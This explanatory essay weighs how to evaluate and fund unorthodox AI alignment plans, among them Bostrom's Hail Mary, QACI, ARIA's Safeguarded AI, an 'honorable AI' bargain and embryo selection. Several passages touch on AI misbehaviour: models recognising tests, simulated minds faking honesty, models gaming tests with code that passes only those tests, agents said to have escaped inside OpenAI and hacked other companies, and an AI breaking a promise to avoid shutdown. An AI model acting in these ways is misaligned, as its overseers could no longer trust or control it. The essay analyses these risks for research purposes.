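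Wentworth mainly argued that checking is hard when someone may be trying to fool the checker, who then has to rule out every possible trick. Christiano agreed that it is extremely hard to tell whether software has a security hole, but said that once somebody finds one, others can usually confirm it easily. People can therefore use AI systems to look for flaws and then check the reports. He asked for an example of a hole that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common.

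Another difficulty, raised by a reader, is that a plan may improve each time critics find a flaw and the author fixes it, without anyone gaining a good reason to think that no flaws remain. Two flaws may also be easy to fix separately but hard to fix together. For example, a medical test can avoid missing sick people by always coming back positive, or avoid alarming healthy people by always coming back negative, but designing a test that avoids both errors is much harder.

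If Christiano is right about confirming flaws, open criticism is a good way to eliminate bad plans. It is a weaker way to establish that a plan is good, because the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly critics searched for flaws. If they would find a fatal flaw in 80% of unsound plans, surviving their criticism multiplies the odds that a plan is sound by five, which would raise a 1% chance to about 5%.

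### Soares's two tests

Nate Soares has used two tests that don't require a reader to check a whole plan. One is whether the plan addresses the hard part of alignment. In 2022, he reviewed several other researchers' plans and argued that most did not. He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point, perhaps suddenly, carry over to many new kinds of problem, but that its good behaviour will not. A reader can look for the step that deals with this, and if there isn't one, the quality of the other steps hardly matters.

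This test is quick, but it depends on knowing what the hard part is. One of QACI's defenders said that a formula for a good goal would be real progress but not a solution, because nobody knows how to train an AI system to pursue an arbitrary goal. People could therefore disagree about whether QACI addresses the hard part, depending on whether they think it is choosing the goal or getting a system to adopt any chosen goal.

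For the other test, Soares imagines someone about to switch on an artificial general intelligence that is supposed to end the period of danger by some decisive action. This person is at least 50% confident that it will do so in a good way, and Soares wants to know why. He does not ask for a proof, which he says would be crazy. He groups the possible answers by where the confidence comes from.

Soares thinks people could not tell whether the system's plan is safe by reading it, because they could not understand a plan powerful enough to end the danger. The plan might be an enormous string of commands that makes DNA for a microscopic factory, and nobody could confirm that it does nothing else. Or it might be to build a laboratory, run experiments, and decide what to do next from the results. People would then have to trust the system's later decisions, which they could not read in advance.

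People might instead be confident because they understand how the system thinks. Soares doubts this because developers train these systems rather than design their thoughts, and know little about what goes on inside them. He considers this his weakest objection and notes that many researchers are working on the problem.

The remaining way to judge a plan is by whether the system has done many similar tasks well. Soares knows of no decisive action that people could practise safely, and he expects a system clever enough to carry one out to know when it is no longer practising. Since he wrote this, models have sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which makes his worry more concrete.

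Soares's pessimism rests on his stated assumption that an early system could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. He says he has trouble imagining a slower transition and invites others to describe one. If AI systems become powerful gradually, people will learn something about the next generation from each generation's record, and a good record will be a better reason for confidence than he allows. His question about where confidence would come from is still useful to someone who rejects this assumption, because a plan is incomplete if its author can't answer it.

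### How reviewers treat novel proposals

Defenders of unorthodox plans often suspect that experts reject such plans just for being strange. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested something close to this in a real grant competition at an American medical school (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). Researchers submitted 150 short proposals for work on diseases of the hormone system. The twelve best would each win $2,500 and help define a second round with $1 million in grants.

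The organisers recruited 142 accomplished researchers from the school as evaluators. About a third had published on these diseases. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly chosen proposals for impact from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators did not know who wrote the proposals or who else was scoring them, and the applicants did not know who scored theirs.

A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. They estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one if the two were otherwise alike. Most of this penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

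Evaluators were also harsher on work close to their own field. Scores were about 1.1 points higher in the most distant pairings of evaluator and proposal than in the closest. The organisers had assigned the proposals at random, so expertise caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think experts see more of a proposal's faults. Ranking the proposals by their closest expert's score alone would have moved each one by about 32 places out of 150 on average.

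The evidence about novelty is weaker, because nobody can assign novelty at random. The estimate comes from the 689 scores for proposals by the school's own researchers, and it depends heavily on adjustments for the topic, the applicant's record, and features such as the number of references. Without adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Nobody knew how good the proposals really were, either. Boudreau and colleagues believe that evaluators misjudge unfamiliar ideas, but they accept that very novel work may have worse prospects on average. The effect sounds more modest in their earlier working paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), where a proposal one standard deviation more novel than another would rank 4.5 percentile points lower on average, or about seven places out of 150.

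A bias like this would make rejection less informative. In the earlier example, a plan that reviewers reject has a 0.13% chance of being sound, down from 1%. If strangeness made them reject half of the sound plans they would otherwise have passed, a rejected plan would still have a 0.7% chance. That is below 1%, so the bias is no reason to think a particular rejected plan is good. Approval would also be less informative, since only 2% of the plans they passed would be sound.

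It does suggest asking experts for specific objections, such as a claim that step four cannot work, rather than a score. Anyone can check such a claim, whereas a low score might reflect a fatal flaw or only unfamiliarity. The experts closest to a plan are the most likely to find its flaws, but in a small field they may also be the author's friends or rivals. The medical school could hide the applicants' names, but most people who work on alignment would recognise who wrote an unusual plan.

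### Paying for a plan in stages

Funders can pay for a small piece of work first and judge a plan by the results, not by the written argument alone. Suppose ten long shots each have a 2% chance of being good, meaning they would work if fully developed. A first stage costs 1 unit per plan and keeps 90% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones. Full development costs another 20 units for each plan kept.

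On average, the ten plans include 0.2 good ones, of which 0.18 survive. About 1.96 of the 9.8 bad ones survive too. The first stage costs 10 units and the rest costs about 43, so the funder gets 0.34 successes per 100 units. Paying 20 units for one untested plan gives 0.10 successes per 100 units, so working in stages is more than three times as efficient.

This advantage depends on how many bad plans the first stage eliminates.

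| Share of bad plans that survive the first stage | Successes per 100 units | Compared with funding untested plans |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.77 | 7.7 times as many |
| 20% | 0.34 | 3.4 times as many |
| 50% | 0.16 | 1.6 times as many |
| 80% | 0.11 | 1.1 times as many |

A good first stage focuses on the part of the plan most likely to fail. The proposer of a mathematical plan could try to write out the step others find least believable, or the funder could pay outside critics to look for a fatal flaw. Early success on the easy parts is encouraging but doesn't help separate good plans from bad ones, because most bad plans have easy parts too.

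Hard-to-verify plans benefit less from this approach. If half of the bad ones have flaws that appear only when people rely on them, early stages can eliminate at most the other half, and the advantage falls to 1.6 times or less. People also can't tell from staging alone which of the surviving plans to trust. In the original example, about two of the ten plans survive, and each has only an 8% chance of being good. If people can carry out just one, it will probably be a bad one unless full development also produces evidence about which one works.

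### Portfolios and correlated failures

Funding several long shots instead of one is a familiar strategy in philanthropy. In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", Karnofsky compared it to venture capital, where a few very large successes make up for many failures. He said Open Philanthropy was willing to support work with a more than 90% chance of failing if the expected value was high enough. It would not require strong evidence first, and did not expect to be able to fully justify every decision in writing. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, who paid for much of the early research on the contraceptive pill.

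People could see that the pill worked because women took it and did not become pregnant. Start-up investors can also count their successes, but judging a funder that way takes a long time. If each grant has a 5% chance of succeeding, there is a 21% chance that thirty in a row will fail, and if each has a 1% chance, there is a 74% chance. Thirty failures are therefore only weak evidence that the funder chooses badly. Funders of plans for superintelligence can't expect even one clear success before the outcome is settled, so they have little chance to learn from their record.

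A portfolio also protects a funder only if its projects fail for different reasons. If the ten long shots in the earlier example are independent, there is about a 17% chance that at least one good plan survives the first stage. Suppose instead that all ten depend on one assumption that has a 4% chance of being true, and that each has a 50% chance of working if it is true. Each still has a 2% chance overall, so the expected number of successes is the same. But the chance of at least one success falls to about 4%, because the projects now tend to succeed or fail together.

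One working plan may be enough to prevent extinction, and nine more would add little, whereas an investor gains from every company that succeeds. People who want to avoid extinction should therefore care more about the chance that at least one plan works than about the average number that do. This can justify funding a slightly worse plan with different assumptions over another variation on the best one. People who learned from the same teachers and read the same forum may share more assumptions in their plans than they realise.

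### When to stop, and when to tolerate failure

People who have worked on a plan for three years will usually find a reason to continue for a fourth. A funder can guard against this by agreeing with them in advance what result, by what date, would end the project. Suppose a plan has a 2% chance of being good, and that 90% of good plans would reach a certain milestone within two years, compared with 20% of bad ones. Reaching the milestone would raise the plan's chance of being good to about 8%, and missing it would lower that chance to about 0.25%. After a miss, the same money would be about eight times as useful on a new plan with a 2% chance.

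The funder should write down the milestone before work begins. If the author can later replace it with an easier one that 80% of bad plans would also reach, success raises the chance that the plan is good only from 2% to 2.2%.

MIRI has been reluctant to make this kind of commitment. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a potential donor asked which of MIRI's projects had been great successes and how it could tell. An employee, who was not speaking for the organisation, answered that MIRI needs the freedom to try odd things that have a small chance of working, without having to fully justify each one. The employee added that staff's private estimates of a project's chance of success seem to be about right. Outsiders could check that claim if MIRI published dated estimates, even if it kept the project details secret.

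Strict rules can also end good projects too early. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared two ways of funding biologists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports people more than particular projects, gives them years of freedom, and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health, the main government funder, gives shorter grants with defined goals and is less forgiving when deciding on renewals.

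Azoulay and colleagues compared changes in the work of Hughes investigators with changes in the work of similarly accomplished scientists who had won early-career prizes. They estimated that the Hughes programme increased the number of papers its investigators published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also moved into new topics more often. They produced 35% more flops, meaning papers that attracted fewer citations than any of their earlier work.

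The Hughes institute did not choose its investigators at random, and may have picked people who were about to do their best work anyway. It also gave them several advantages at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from tolerance of failure. Still, the result fits the arithmetic of staged funding. Suppose a harsher first stage keeps only 30% of good plans but also only 5% of bad ones. That stage is nearly as efficient as the original, with 0.29 successes per 100 units, but it finds only a third as many good plans. The loss might not matter to a funder with thousands of proposals, but it would be much worse in a field with only a handful of unorthodox plans.

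A funder can tolerate some failures and still have a stopping rule by specifying which failures would trigger it. Two years without a publication may mean only that the problem is hard, but if a necessary step is proved impossible, the funder should end the project, or at least that version of it.

We can learn much less from the biologists' results about whether to carry out a plan. A biologist whose experiment fails can try another one, and other scientists eventually find out which papers were right. The study measured success by citations, but a much-cited alignment paper could still describe a plan that would fail. The Hughes institute lost only some money and time on the extra flops, while a single flop with a superintelligence could kill everyone. The study therefore gives some support for patience with people still researching a strange plan, but almost none for letting them try it.

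## Which unorthodox plans have been proposed, and what became of them?

A British government agency set aside tens of millions of pounds for one unorthodox plan for surviving advanced AI. Three others exist only in writing, one as a paper, one as a series of blog posts, and one as a sketch whose author seriously doubts it. A fifth plan, to make people more intelligent before anyone builds a superintelligence, depends on techniques that fertility companies are developing for other reasons. Each plan starts from a guess about why ordinary alignment research will fail, and that guess explains most of what looks strange about the plan.

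### Bostrom's Hail Mary

Ten years ago, many people who worried about superintelligence imagined that programmers would write its goal directly into it. Programmers knew how to specify a goal like calculating as many digits of pi as possible, but an AI with that goal was unlikely to be safe. An AI might be safe if it did what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer, but nobody could put that goal into code. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (December 2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom looked for something simpler that might still save part of the future.

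He proposed making the AI follow the lead of other superintelligences that may exist elsewhere in the universe. Some of their makers may have solved the problem we failed to solve, and some of those AIs may care about species like ours.

In the first version, our AI would copy whatever physical structures it thinks alien AIs build. That requires a definition of a good copy. We consider a large human more like a small human than like a cylinder of the large human's size and weight, but the cylinder might be closer by a crude physical measure. In a later version, our AI would work out what instructions alien AIs would send if asked, and then carry them out. The programmers would have to define, in code, what counts as an alien superintelligence and what it means to ask one a question.

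The 2014 paper added a version based on trade. It uses what Bostrom calls a porous value, which covers a huge region of space but takes up almost no room in it. His example is an AI that wants other superintelligences to make a "cookie", a small data file that takes almost no resources to make.

1. People build an AI that wants as many distant AIs as possible to make the cookie.
2. Our AI can't reach those distant places, so it can't satisfy this wish alone.
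3. A distant AI works out that AIs like ours probably exist, and guesses what the cookie is.
4. It makes the file, expecting our AI to give some weight to its wishes in return.
5. Our AI works out that distant AIs reason in this way, and keeps its side of the bargain.

Philosophers call this acausal trade, because the two sides never communicate or affect each other. Each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. If some of the distant AIs care about the species that build AIs, they could use their share of influence to have our AI look after us. Our AI would be well placed to do it because, unlike them, it would know who lives on Earth.

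The cookie can be a small addition to another goal. Leaving out a tiny extra term, Bostrom proposes

total value = U₁ × (1 + γU₂)

where U₁ measures success at the main goal, U₂ is the share of distant AIs that make the cookie, and γ sets how much the cookie matters. Suppose the attempt to give the AI a good main goal fails, and it wants only paperclips. With γ at 0.1, it would still give up as much as 9% of its paperclips to move U₂ from zero to one.

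Bostrom imagines that this AI controls 100 billion galaxies and can persuade 1% of distant AIs to make the cookie. He says it would give up as many as a billion galaxies for that, but his formula gives about 100 million, because a tenth of 1% is one part in a thousand. He then assumes that the distant AIs capture 1% of the gains from the trade, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have 1% of the influence within that group. People would end up with a thousand galaxies on his figures, or a hundred on the corrected ones. The error doesn't affect his point that people could do very well with a tiny share of an enormous future.

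Bostrom presents this plan as a second-best option if nobody manages to encode a better goal in time. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum therefore objected to the name "Hail Mary", which refers to a desperate long pass in American football that almost never succeeds, because the reader took Bostrom to be seeking a high chance of a small win. The reader is right that the win would be small, but the plan may not be likely to work, even if its goal is easier to write than the ideal one. Bostrom claims only "some chance" of an acceptable outcome, and the trade requires superintelligences to exist elsewhere, guess the cookie, and deal fairly with partners they will never meet.

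Bostrom checked the design for bad incentives and found several, although nobody can test whether distant AIs would trade. If U₂ counts every AI that makes the cookie, an alien AI can gain influence by making copies of itself. Counting only AIs that arose independently removes that incentive but creates a weaker one to stop other AIs from arising. Our AI might also refuse to give anything in return for the cookies if it expects others to do so. To prevent this, the definition could count only cookies made specifically to trade with our AI, but that is also difficult to put into code.

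He also completely rejected a design that used the human genome as the cookie, so that only AIs from human-like civilisations would know the recipe. In a small universe, probably nobody else has our DNA, so nobody else could make the cookie. A universe large enough to contain our DNA twice would have so many other species building AIs with DNA cookies that almost any genome would attract some trading partner. An alien AI could then make genomes at random, so the recipe would no longer single out civilisations like ours.

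A more basic objection has become stronger since 2014. Developers who train AI systems by trial and error don't know how to install an exact formula as a goal. If they could install the cookie reliably, they would already have solved much of the alignment problem. Bostrom would presumably reply that simple goals will be easier to install than complex ones. That may be true, but a goal that is easy to write in code can still be hard to instil by training, and a data file that alien minds can guess is that kind of goal.

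Bostrom assumes that the distant AIs are, on balance, indifferent to us. But the trade could also go badly if a few of them wanted to cause suffering, because they could use the same cookies to gain influence. He warns against adding values that may be evil, but a porous value lets the AIs that supply the cookies choose what they get in return.

The plan has remained a paper. No AI company is known to have tried to give a model a porous value.

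### QACI: deferring to a person in the past

Leake's QACI plan would have an AI defer to one person sitting at a desk before the AI existed, rather than to beings in distant galaxies, as Bostrom proposed. Leake explained the plan in a dialogue between anime characters.

1. A person generates a huge file of random data on a computer, perhaps several gigabytes long.
2. The person opens the file. If it held a question, they would think for a while and save an answer in a second file. In fact it holds only noise.
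3. A mathematical formula searches all possible computations, which should include one that produces our universe, for places where this file appears. The file is so long and random that it should appear almost nowhere else.
4. The formula replaces the noise with a question and asks what the second file would then have contained.
5. The first question asks for an action that would save the world. Each answer becomes the next question, until one begins with an agreed phrase that means the person has finished. The rest of that answer is a piece of mathematics that scores possible actions.
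6. The AI looks for the action with the highest expected score, outputs it and stops.

The conversation in the fourth and fifth steps is hypothetical, so the AI has to estimate how it would have gone. By passing notes to themselves through many imagined sessions, the person could think about the problem for far longer than anyone has in reality.

Using a past session is meant to prevent manipulation. An AI that asks a living person what they want can trick them into giving an answer that makes its job easy. The formula requires the session to have ended before the AI starts, so nothing the AI does can change what the person would have said. Because the AI outputs only one action, nobody has to work out in advance how it should learn from the results. Leake expects this action to be the launch of a better AI, which would then do the work.

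The hardest part of the formula is replacing the noise with a question while leaving everything else unchanged. Leake uses pairs of programs to do this. The first program splits the state of the world into the question file and everything else, and the second puts the world back together with a different file in place of the original. Running the first program on the altered world should then return the new file. Very many pairs would pass this test, including absurd ones, so the formula gives more weight to pairs that are short, run quickly and change little else.

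No computer can evaluate this formula exactly. It weights programs by simplicity, and no general method can find the shortest program for a task because none can reliably tell which candidates will run forever. The formula also sums over infinitely many possible worlds, so Leake keeps the total finite by giving later steps of a computation less weight, in proportion to one over the square of the step's number. The thousandth step has a millionth of the weight of the first. If the weight halved at every step, the thousandth would have less than one part in 10^300, and a universe as old as ours would hardly count.

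Leake answers that an AI needs only good guesses. A person can guess whether somebody they know is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. They don't need to do the full calculation, which would mean simulating the history of the universe up to that moment. An AI cleverer than us should be able to guess at least as well, and could ask people for help.

That shows useful guesses are possible, but QACI needs a long chain of them. If the person's thinking takes a hundred sessions, and the AI predicts each one well enough 99% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of getting through the whole chain without a serious mistake. In later sessions, the person might notice and correct some mistakes, or build on them.

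Leake did not expect the plan to succeed in most possible futures, or perhaps even in a tenth of them, but believed that it would account for most of the successes. "If alignment is hard we need my plan," Leake wrote in a comment, adding that alignment was still very likely to be hard. This is close to the no-alternative argument, except that Leake compared the plan with the baseline chance, aiming for a machine reliable enough that launching it would be better than not launching it.

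The comparison is simple for a plan like this one, because the AI's action would settle the future for good or ill. The gain formula had p for the chance of rescuing a lost world and h for the chance of ruining a safe one. If a launch leads to a good outcome with probability q whatever would have happened otherwise, then p is q, h is 1 − q, and the formula reduces to

gain = q − b

Launching a machine with a 5% chance of working raises the chance of success by three percentage points if the baseline is 2%, but lowers it by fifteen if the baseline is 20%.

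People can already inspect the mathematics. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, wrote out the whole formula and said they believed it had most of the critical details. Researchers could also try the file-finding part in a small artificial world. Leake's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. If the formula picked out the wrong thing in a world that simple, there would be little reason to trust it in ours.

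QACI's main difficulty, like the cookie's, is that nobody knows how to make an AI pursue an exact formula. Leake listed this among the plan's open problems, but thought it easier than ordinary alignment because the AI only has to do its best at a mathematical problem. People would have to keep the AI sealed off until it produces its answer, so that it can't take over computers to help with the calculation. A commenter pointed out that such a system probably has to be strongly superintelligent to be useful, so nobody could start with a weak version and gradually increase its power. An Orthogonal researcher replied that they had changed the formula to score actions instead of whole worlds. A weaker system might then produce something modest, such as written advice on how to end the danger.

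Another commenter asked what would happen if the person at the desk had bad values, or good values and poor judgement, and gave Mao Zedong and the convicted cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried as examples. A defender was 60% confident that nearly everyone would reach nearly the same values if they were rational enough, but admitted that if this was wrong, bad values would be a huge problem for the plan. The commenter wanted to point the AI at some social process that most people could justifiably trust. The plan would then depend less on one person, but the process would be much more complicated to find in the formula.

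Leake also had an unusual reply to people who thought language models had made such ideas obsolete. Leake argued that an AI that coherently pursued a goal would kill everyone soon after somebody published the method, so survivors only see weaker kinds of AI and learn little from them about how hard the dangerous kind is to build. This theory is very hard to test, because survivors would see the same things whether dangerous AI was close or far away. Leake described work on aligning language models as chasing a chimera. The agents that got loose inside OpenAI and hacked other companies were built on language models, which suggests that this work addressed a real danger.

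In *Orthogonal*, Leake announced the organisation in 2023 and expected significant progress within "months to years". So far it has produced a body of theory, including a detailed goal for an AI. Nobody has an AI that could be given that goal, and *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* still lists a group of posts on the problem of finding the file.

### Safeguarded AI: proofs in place of trust

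QACI uses mathematics to specify the goals an AI should have, while David Dalrymple (known as davidad) wanted to use mathematics to check what an AI does. He became a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research. His programme there, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million, according to *Theoretical Foundations*, a reference page on alignment research.

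Suppose people want an advanced AI to run an electricity grid.

1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid and of whatever can affect it, including what they are unsure about.
2. People write a formal specification, which says exactly which outcomes are unacceptable and how unlikely they must be.
3. The AI designs a way of controlling the grid, and supplies a proof that the design meets the specification in every situation the model allows.
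4. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and people use the design only if it passes.

This approach is appealing because nobody has to understand or trust the AI. A proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, so a simple program could reject a faulty design even from an AI far smarter than the people using it. A proof also covers cases that nobody has tried. A sorting program that works on a million test lists could still fail on the next one, but a proof that it always works applies to every list.

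Critics object that the proof covers only a model of the world. If the proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the model leaves out something important, people can't be much more than 95% sure of safety. A clever AI might also find the omission and exploit it. The specification is also hard to write. Engineers can state the voltage range a grid must stay within, but nobody knows how to define harm to humanity that precisely.

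Defenders can reply that engineers already have good models of grids and aircraft, that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that a system can switch to a simple backup when its readings stop matching the model. These are good answers for an AI that does one job, but much weaker ones for a superintelligence acting freely in the world. The plan therefore works best if people can get most of what they need from AI without letting it act that freely.

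ARIA divided the work into parts. One part, TA1, was to build the toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs. Another, TA2, was to fund a dedicated team to develop AI systems that could use the toolkit. On 28 November 2025, the agency announced that it had stopped choosing a team for the second phase of TA2 and would expand TA1 instead. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives the reasons in an interview with Dalrymple.

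Dalrymple said that each frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected, and that METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the abilities the TA2 team would have worked on, so funding the team had become much less worthwhile. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues that the programme would more likely than not select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they should stop immediately. Dalrymple agreed once he realised that they could, and so did the chief executive.

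Dalrymple originally aimed the toolkit at systems that control physical equipment. It is now also meant to help people verify software and hardware and audit groups of AI agents. His leading idea for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He chose computer security partly because results there come quickly, which matters more if AI is going to change society soon. There is also a precedent in a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had shown about ten years earlier that formally verified software can be made meaningfully secure. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

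ARIA also plans to release the toolkit for free and hopes that AI companies will train their models on it. A model can cheat a set of tests by writing code that only passes those tests, but cheating is much harder when the checking program requires a proof that the code works in every case.

The change doesn't show that the original plan was wrong, and ARIA says it believes in the vision as much as before. It had good reason to stop funding something it expected to get for free. A plan that is unlikely to succeed can lose its value even if its theory still holds, because other people's progress changes what further work is worth doing. ARIA could react within days because it had divided the money into stages.

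But the change leaves the boldest claim with less support. The second phase of TA2 would have been a step towards an AI that produces designs with proofs for complicated physical systems, and ARIA is now relying on companies to build such an AI for their own reasons. A verified firewall will be useful even if the rest of the plan never works, but it will provide little evidence about whether anyone can write an adequate model of a world that contains a superintelligence.

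At the start of 2026, Safeguarded AI was therefore a well-funded project to build verification tools. Of the three plans so far, it is the only one likely to produce something that people who reject its larger aim will want to use.

### Honorable AI: a bargain with an alien

In late 2025, a researcher posted a plan on the Alignment Forum that depends on having an AI that keeps its promises. The plan does not involve human values or proofs.

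1. People make or find an AI about as intelligent as a human, which could quickly become much more capable if they let it, and which keeps its promises even in extreme situations.
2. They tell it the truth about its position and offer a deal. It must destroy every attempt to build artificial general intelligence for a thousand years and otherwise disturb human life as little as possible. In return, it and its kind may have half of the universe.
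3. If it refuses, it can go on living for a while in its own simulated world. If it promises, they let it act in the real world and improve itself.

A dishonest AI would also say yes, so people can't rely on the promise unless they already know what kind of mind they are dealing with. The author compares the situation to a thought experiment called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if the man will pay on arrival. Once in town, the man has nothing to gain by paying. If the driver can read the man's character, he will give him a lift only if he is the kind of man who would pay anyway.

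The author likes the plan because this kind of honour may be fairly common among possible minds. They suppose that one planet in a hundred produces creatures at least as trustworthy as humans, and that at least a hundred people alive today, or about one in a hundred million, could be relied on to keep such a promise to aliens. Multiplying these gives a chance of at least one in ten billion that a random creature of human-level intelligence would be suitable. The author thinks the chance that a random mind shares human values, or willingly lets humans correct it, is far smaller.

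If only one simulated creature in ten billion is suitable, people need an extremely good test to find it. Suppose their test passes every suitable creature but also passes one unsuitable creature in a billion. Only about 9% of the creatures that pass will be suitable. To raise that to 91%, the test could pass no more than one unsuitable creature in a hundred billion. The author imagines examiners reading whatever a creature has written about promises and checking its record of keeping them, and thinks it might take a century to understand one simulated civilisation well enough.

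For the same reason, the author expects that training an AI to behave honourably in tests would mostly produce AIs that only look honourable, and calls it a bad idea to train one to write nice essays about the hitchhiker. The plan would be in serious trouble if creatures in the simulations worked out that somebody outside was looking for an honest one, since they would then have a reason to fake honesty. Claude models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which suggests that it would be hard to keep the creatures from working this out.

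Even a sincere promise might fail. The AI would have to keep it through what might feel like a million years, while changing itself into something much more intelligent. It might lose its mind, or make copies of itself that no longer felt bound. It might decide that a promise does not count when the alternative is having its world switched off. The author replies that a careful mind improving itself has a much easier task than people trying to create a completely new mind that will be kind to them. The author also thinks some honest minds would see the deal as fair, especially if those minds could negotiate.

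The author also worries that searching for one suitable creature could mean creating and ending whole civilisations, and is unsure whether letting each creature live out a long life would make that ethically acceptable.

The author offers the plan mainly as an argument that alignment is possible in principle, and does not claim that it is ready to use. They mean that with 500 years of effort, people could make an alien AI worth releasing if the world otherwise had a 90% chance of being destroyed. By the formula for a launch that settles everything, such an AI would need a better than 10% chance of turning out well. The author finds the argument convincing on some days and not quite convincing on others. They know of no version that anyone could finish before somebody else builds artificial general intelligence, and say that Anthropic would not come close in a race. They also suspect that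 they have missed something simple, because in their experience people who like an alignment plan nearly always have.

The plan's author would much prefer a very long ban on artificial general intelligence, and examines the plan for what it might teach. They don't recommend a large government project to carry it out, since they expect it would either do nothing useful or turn into another race to build dangerous AI. The plan is an awkward example for supporters of the no-alternative argument because its author thinks a better option exists.

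One of the plan's assumptions can be studied now. The author says they would like the plan much less if they could not pick out a real person who would keep such a promise to aliens. Psychologists could test how well people predict who will keep a costly promise when nobody can punish them for breaking it. If people predict other humans poorly, there is little hope that they could predict aliens. As of 2026, the rest of the plan has not been worked out in detail.

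### Making people more intelligent first

The honorable AI plan's author also writes that it may be best if all future top thinkers descend from humans. Some pessimists, including Yudkowsky, think along similar lines. They argue that if alignment is too hard for the people now working on it, humanity should hold AI back and first produce much more intelligent people. Because these people would still be human, others would have a much better idea of what they want than of what a new AI wants.

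The method closest to practice is embryo selection. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. Thousands of genetic variants each affect intelligence very slightly, and a laboratory can add up their estimated effects to score each embryo. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

The expected gain depends on how many embryos there are and how good the score is. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points. Brothers and sisters vary about half as much as strangers do in their scores, if variation is measured by variance, so

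gain in IQ points ≈ k × 15 × √(r/2)

where r is the share of IQ differences between people that the score accounts for, and k is the number of standard deviations by which the best of a group typically stands above its average, as in the table for the optimizer's curse.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the score accounts for 10% of differences | Gain if it accounts for 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 points | 7.8 points |
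| 10 | 5.2 points | 10.3 points |
| 100 | 8.4 points | 16.8 points |
| 1,000 | 10.9 points | 21.7 points |

These figures are optimistic, because scores usually predict differences within a family less well than differences between strangers. One round of IVF rarely yields more than a few usable embryos. Selection can make a child a little more intelligent than the siblings who might have been born instead, but it won't produce large numbers of geniuses.

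More ambitious methods try to avoid these limits. If scientists could make human eggs from ordinary cells, as they have done with mice, parents might have hundreds of embryos to choose from. Laboratories might also breed several generations of cells in a dish, selecting among them each time, before any child is born. Another method is to edit many variants in one embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He went to prison for it. Editing hundreds of variants safely would be far harder than editing one gene.

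A moderate rise in average IQ greatly increases the number of people with very high IQs. If IQs follow a bell curve, about 0.3 people in every 10,000 score above 160. In a group whose average is 20 points higher, about 38 do, roughly 120 times as many. Supporters are counting on this effect, since a few exceptional researchers might matter more to alignment than thousands of good ones.

The main objection is that children take a long time to grow up. A child conceived at the end of 2026 will turn 20 in 2047, and few people do important research much before that age. Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Methods that still need a decade of development would push that date towards 2060.

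Some supporters therefore want to enhance adults. Gene editing in a living brain would avoid the wait, but nobody knows how to deliver hundreds of edits safely to enough brain cells. Many of the relevant genes may also act while the brain is growing, in which case changing them later would achieve little. Devices that connect brains to computers have so far helped paralysed people to type and move cursors, but they are a long way from making healthy people better thinkers. Another possibility is to run a detailed simulation of a human brain at high speed. The honorable AI plan's author thinks that this would be an excellent way to get a trustworthy AI, but that nobody is close to doing it.

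Unless adult editing proves possible soon, enhancement works only if something else holds AI back for decades. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a thirty-year halt, and that more intelligent researchers would raise the chance of solving alignment during it from 30% to 60%. Enhancement would then add three percentage points to the chance of survival, which is a lot for a long shot. But it doesn't support the claim that nothing else has a chance, because it depends on a halt, which many of the pessimists who make that claim consider nearly hopeless.

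More intelligent people might also speed up AI development, since AI companies would want to hire them. Other moral objections have nothing to do with AI. The history of eugenics includes forced sterilisation and murder, and parents who choose freely now could later come under pressure. Supporters answer that they want voluntary choices, and that parents are already allowed to choose embryos to avoid some diseases. These replies address the charge of coercion better than they address the worry that only rich families would benefit.

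As of 2026, a few companies sell embryo tests that include a prediction of intelligence, mostly to parents who have never thought about AI alignment. The first children selected using these tests are still very young. Nobody has raised an adult's intelligence by editing their genes.

### Which plans produced something that people could test

The five plans differ most in how much of each one anybody can try before relying on it.

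| Plan | A part that people can test or check now | What existed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hail Mary | Whether a cookie rule creates bad incentives | A paper, including one design that its author refuted |
| QACI | Whether the formula finds the right file in a toy world | A published formula, but no AI to pursue it |
| Safeguarded AI | Whether verified software resists attack | A funded toolkit and a planned firewall |
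| Honorable AI | How well people predict who will keep a costly promise | A sketch and a list of open questions |
| More intelligent people | Whether genetic scores predict differences between siblings | Commercial embryo tests, but nothing for adults |

Safeguarded AI and embryo selection come out best because both use methods that people already wanted for other purposes. That means there is data on them, and customers and rival groups will notice if something fails. So far, people have mostly just argued about the other three plans. They ruled out the genome cookie that way, but no one has found a strong reason to think that any of the three would work.

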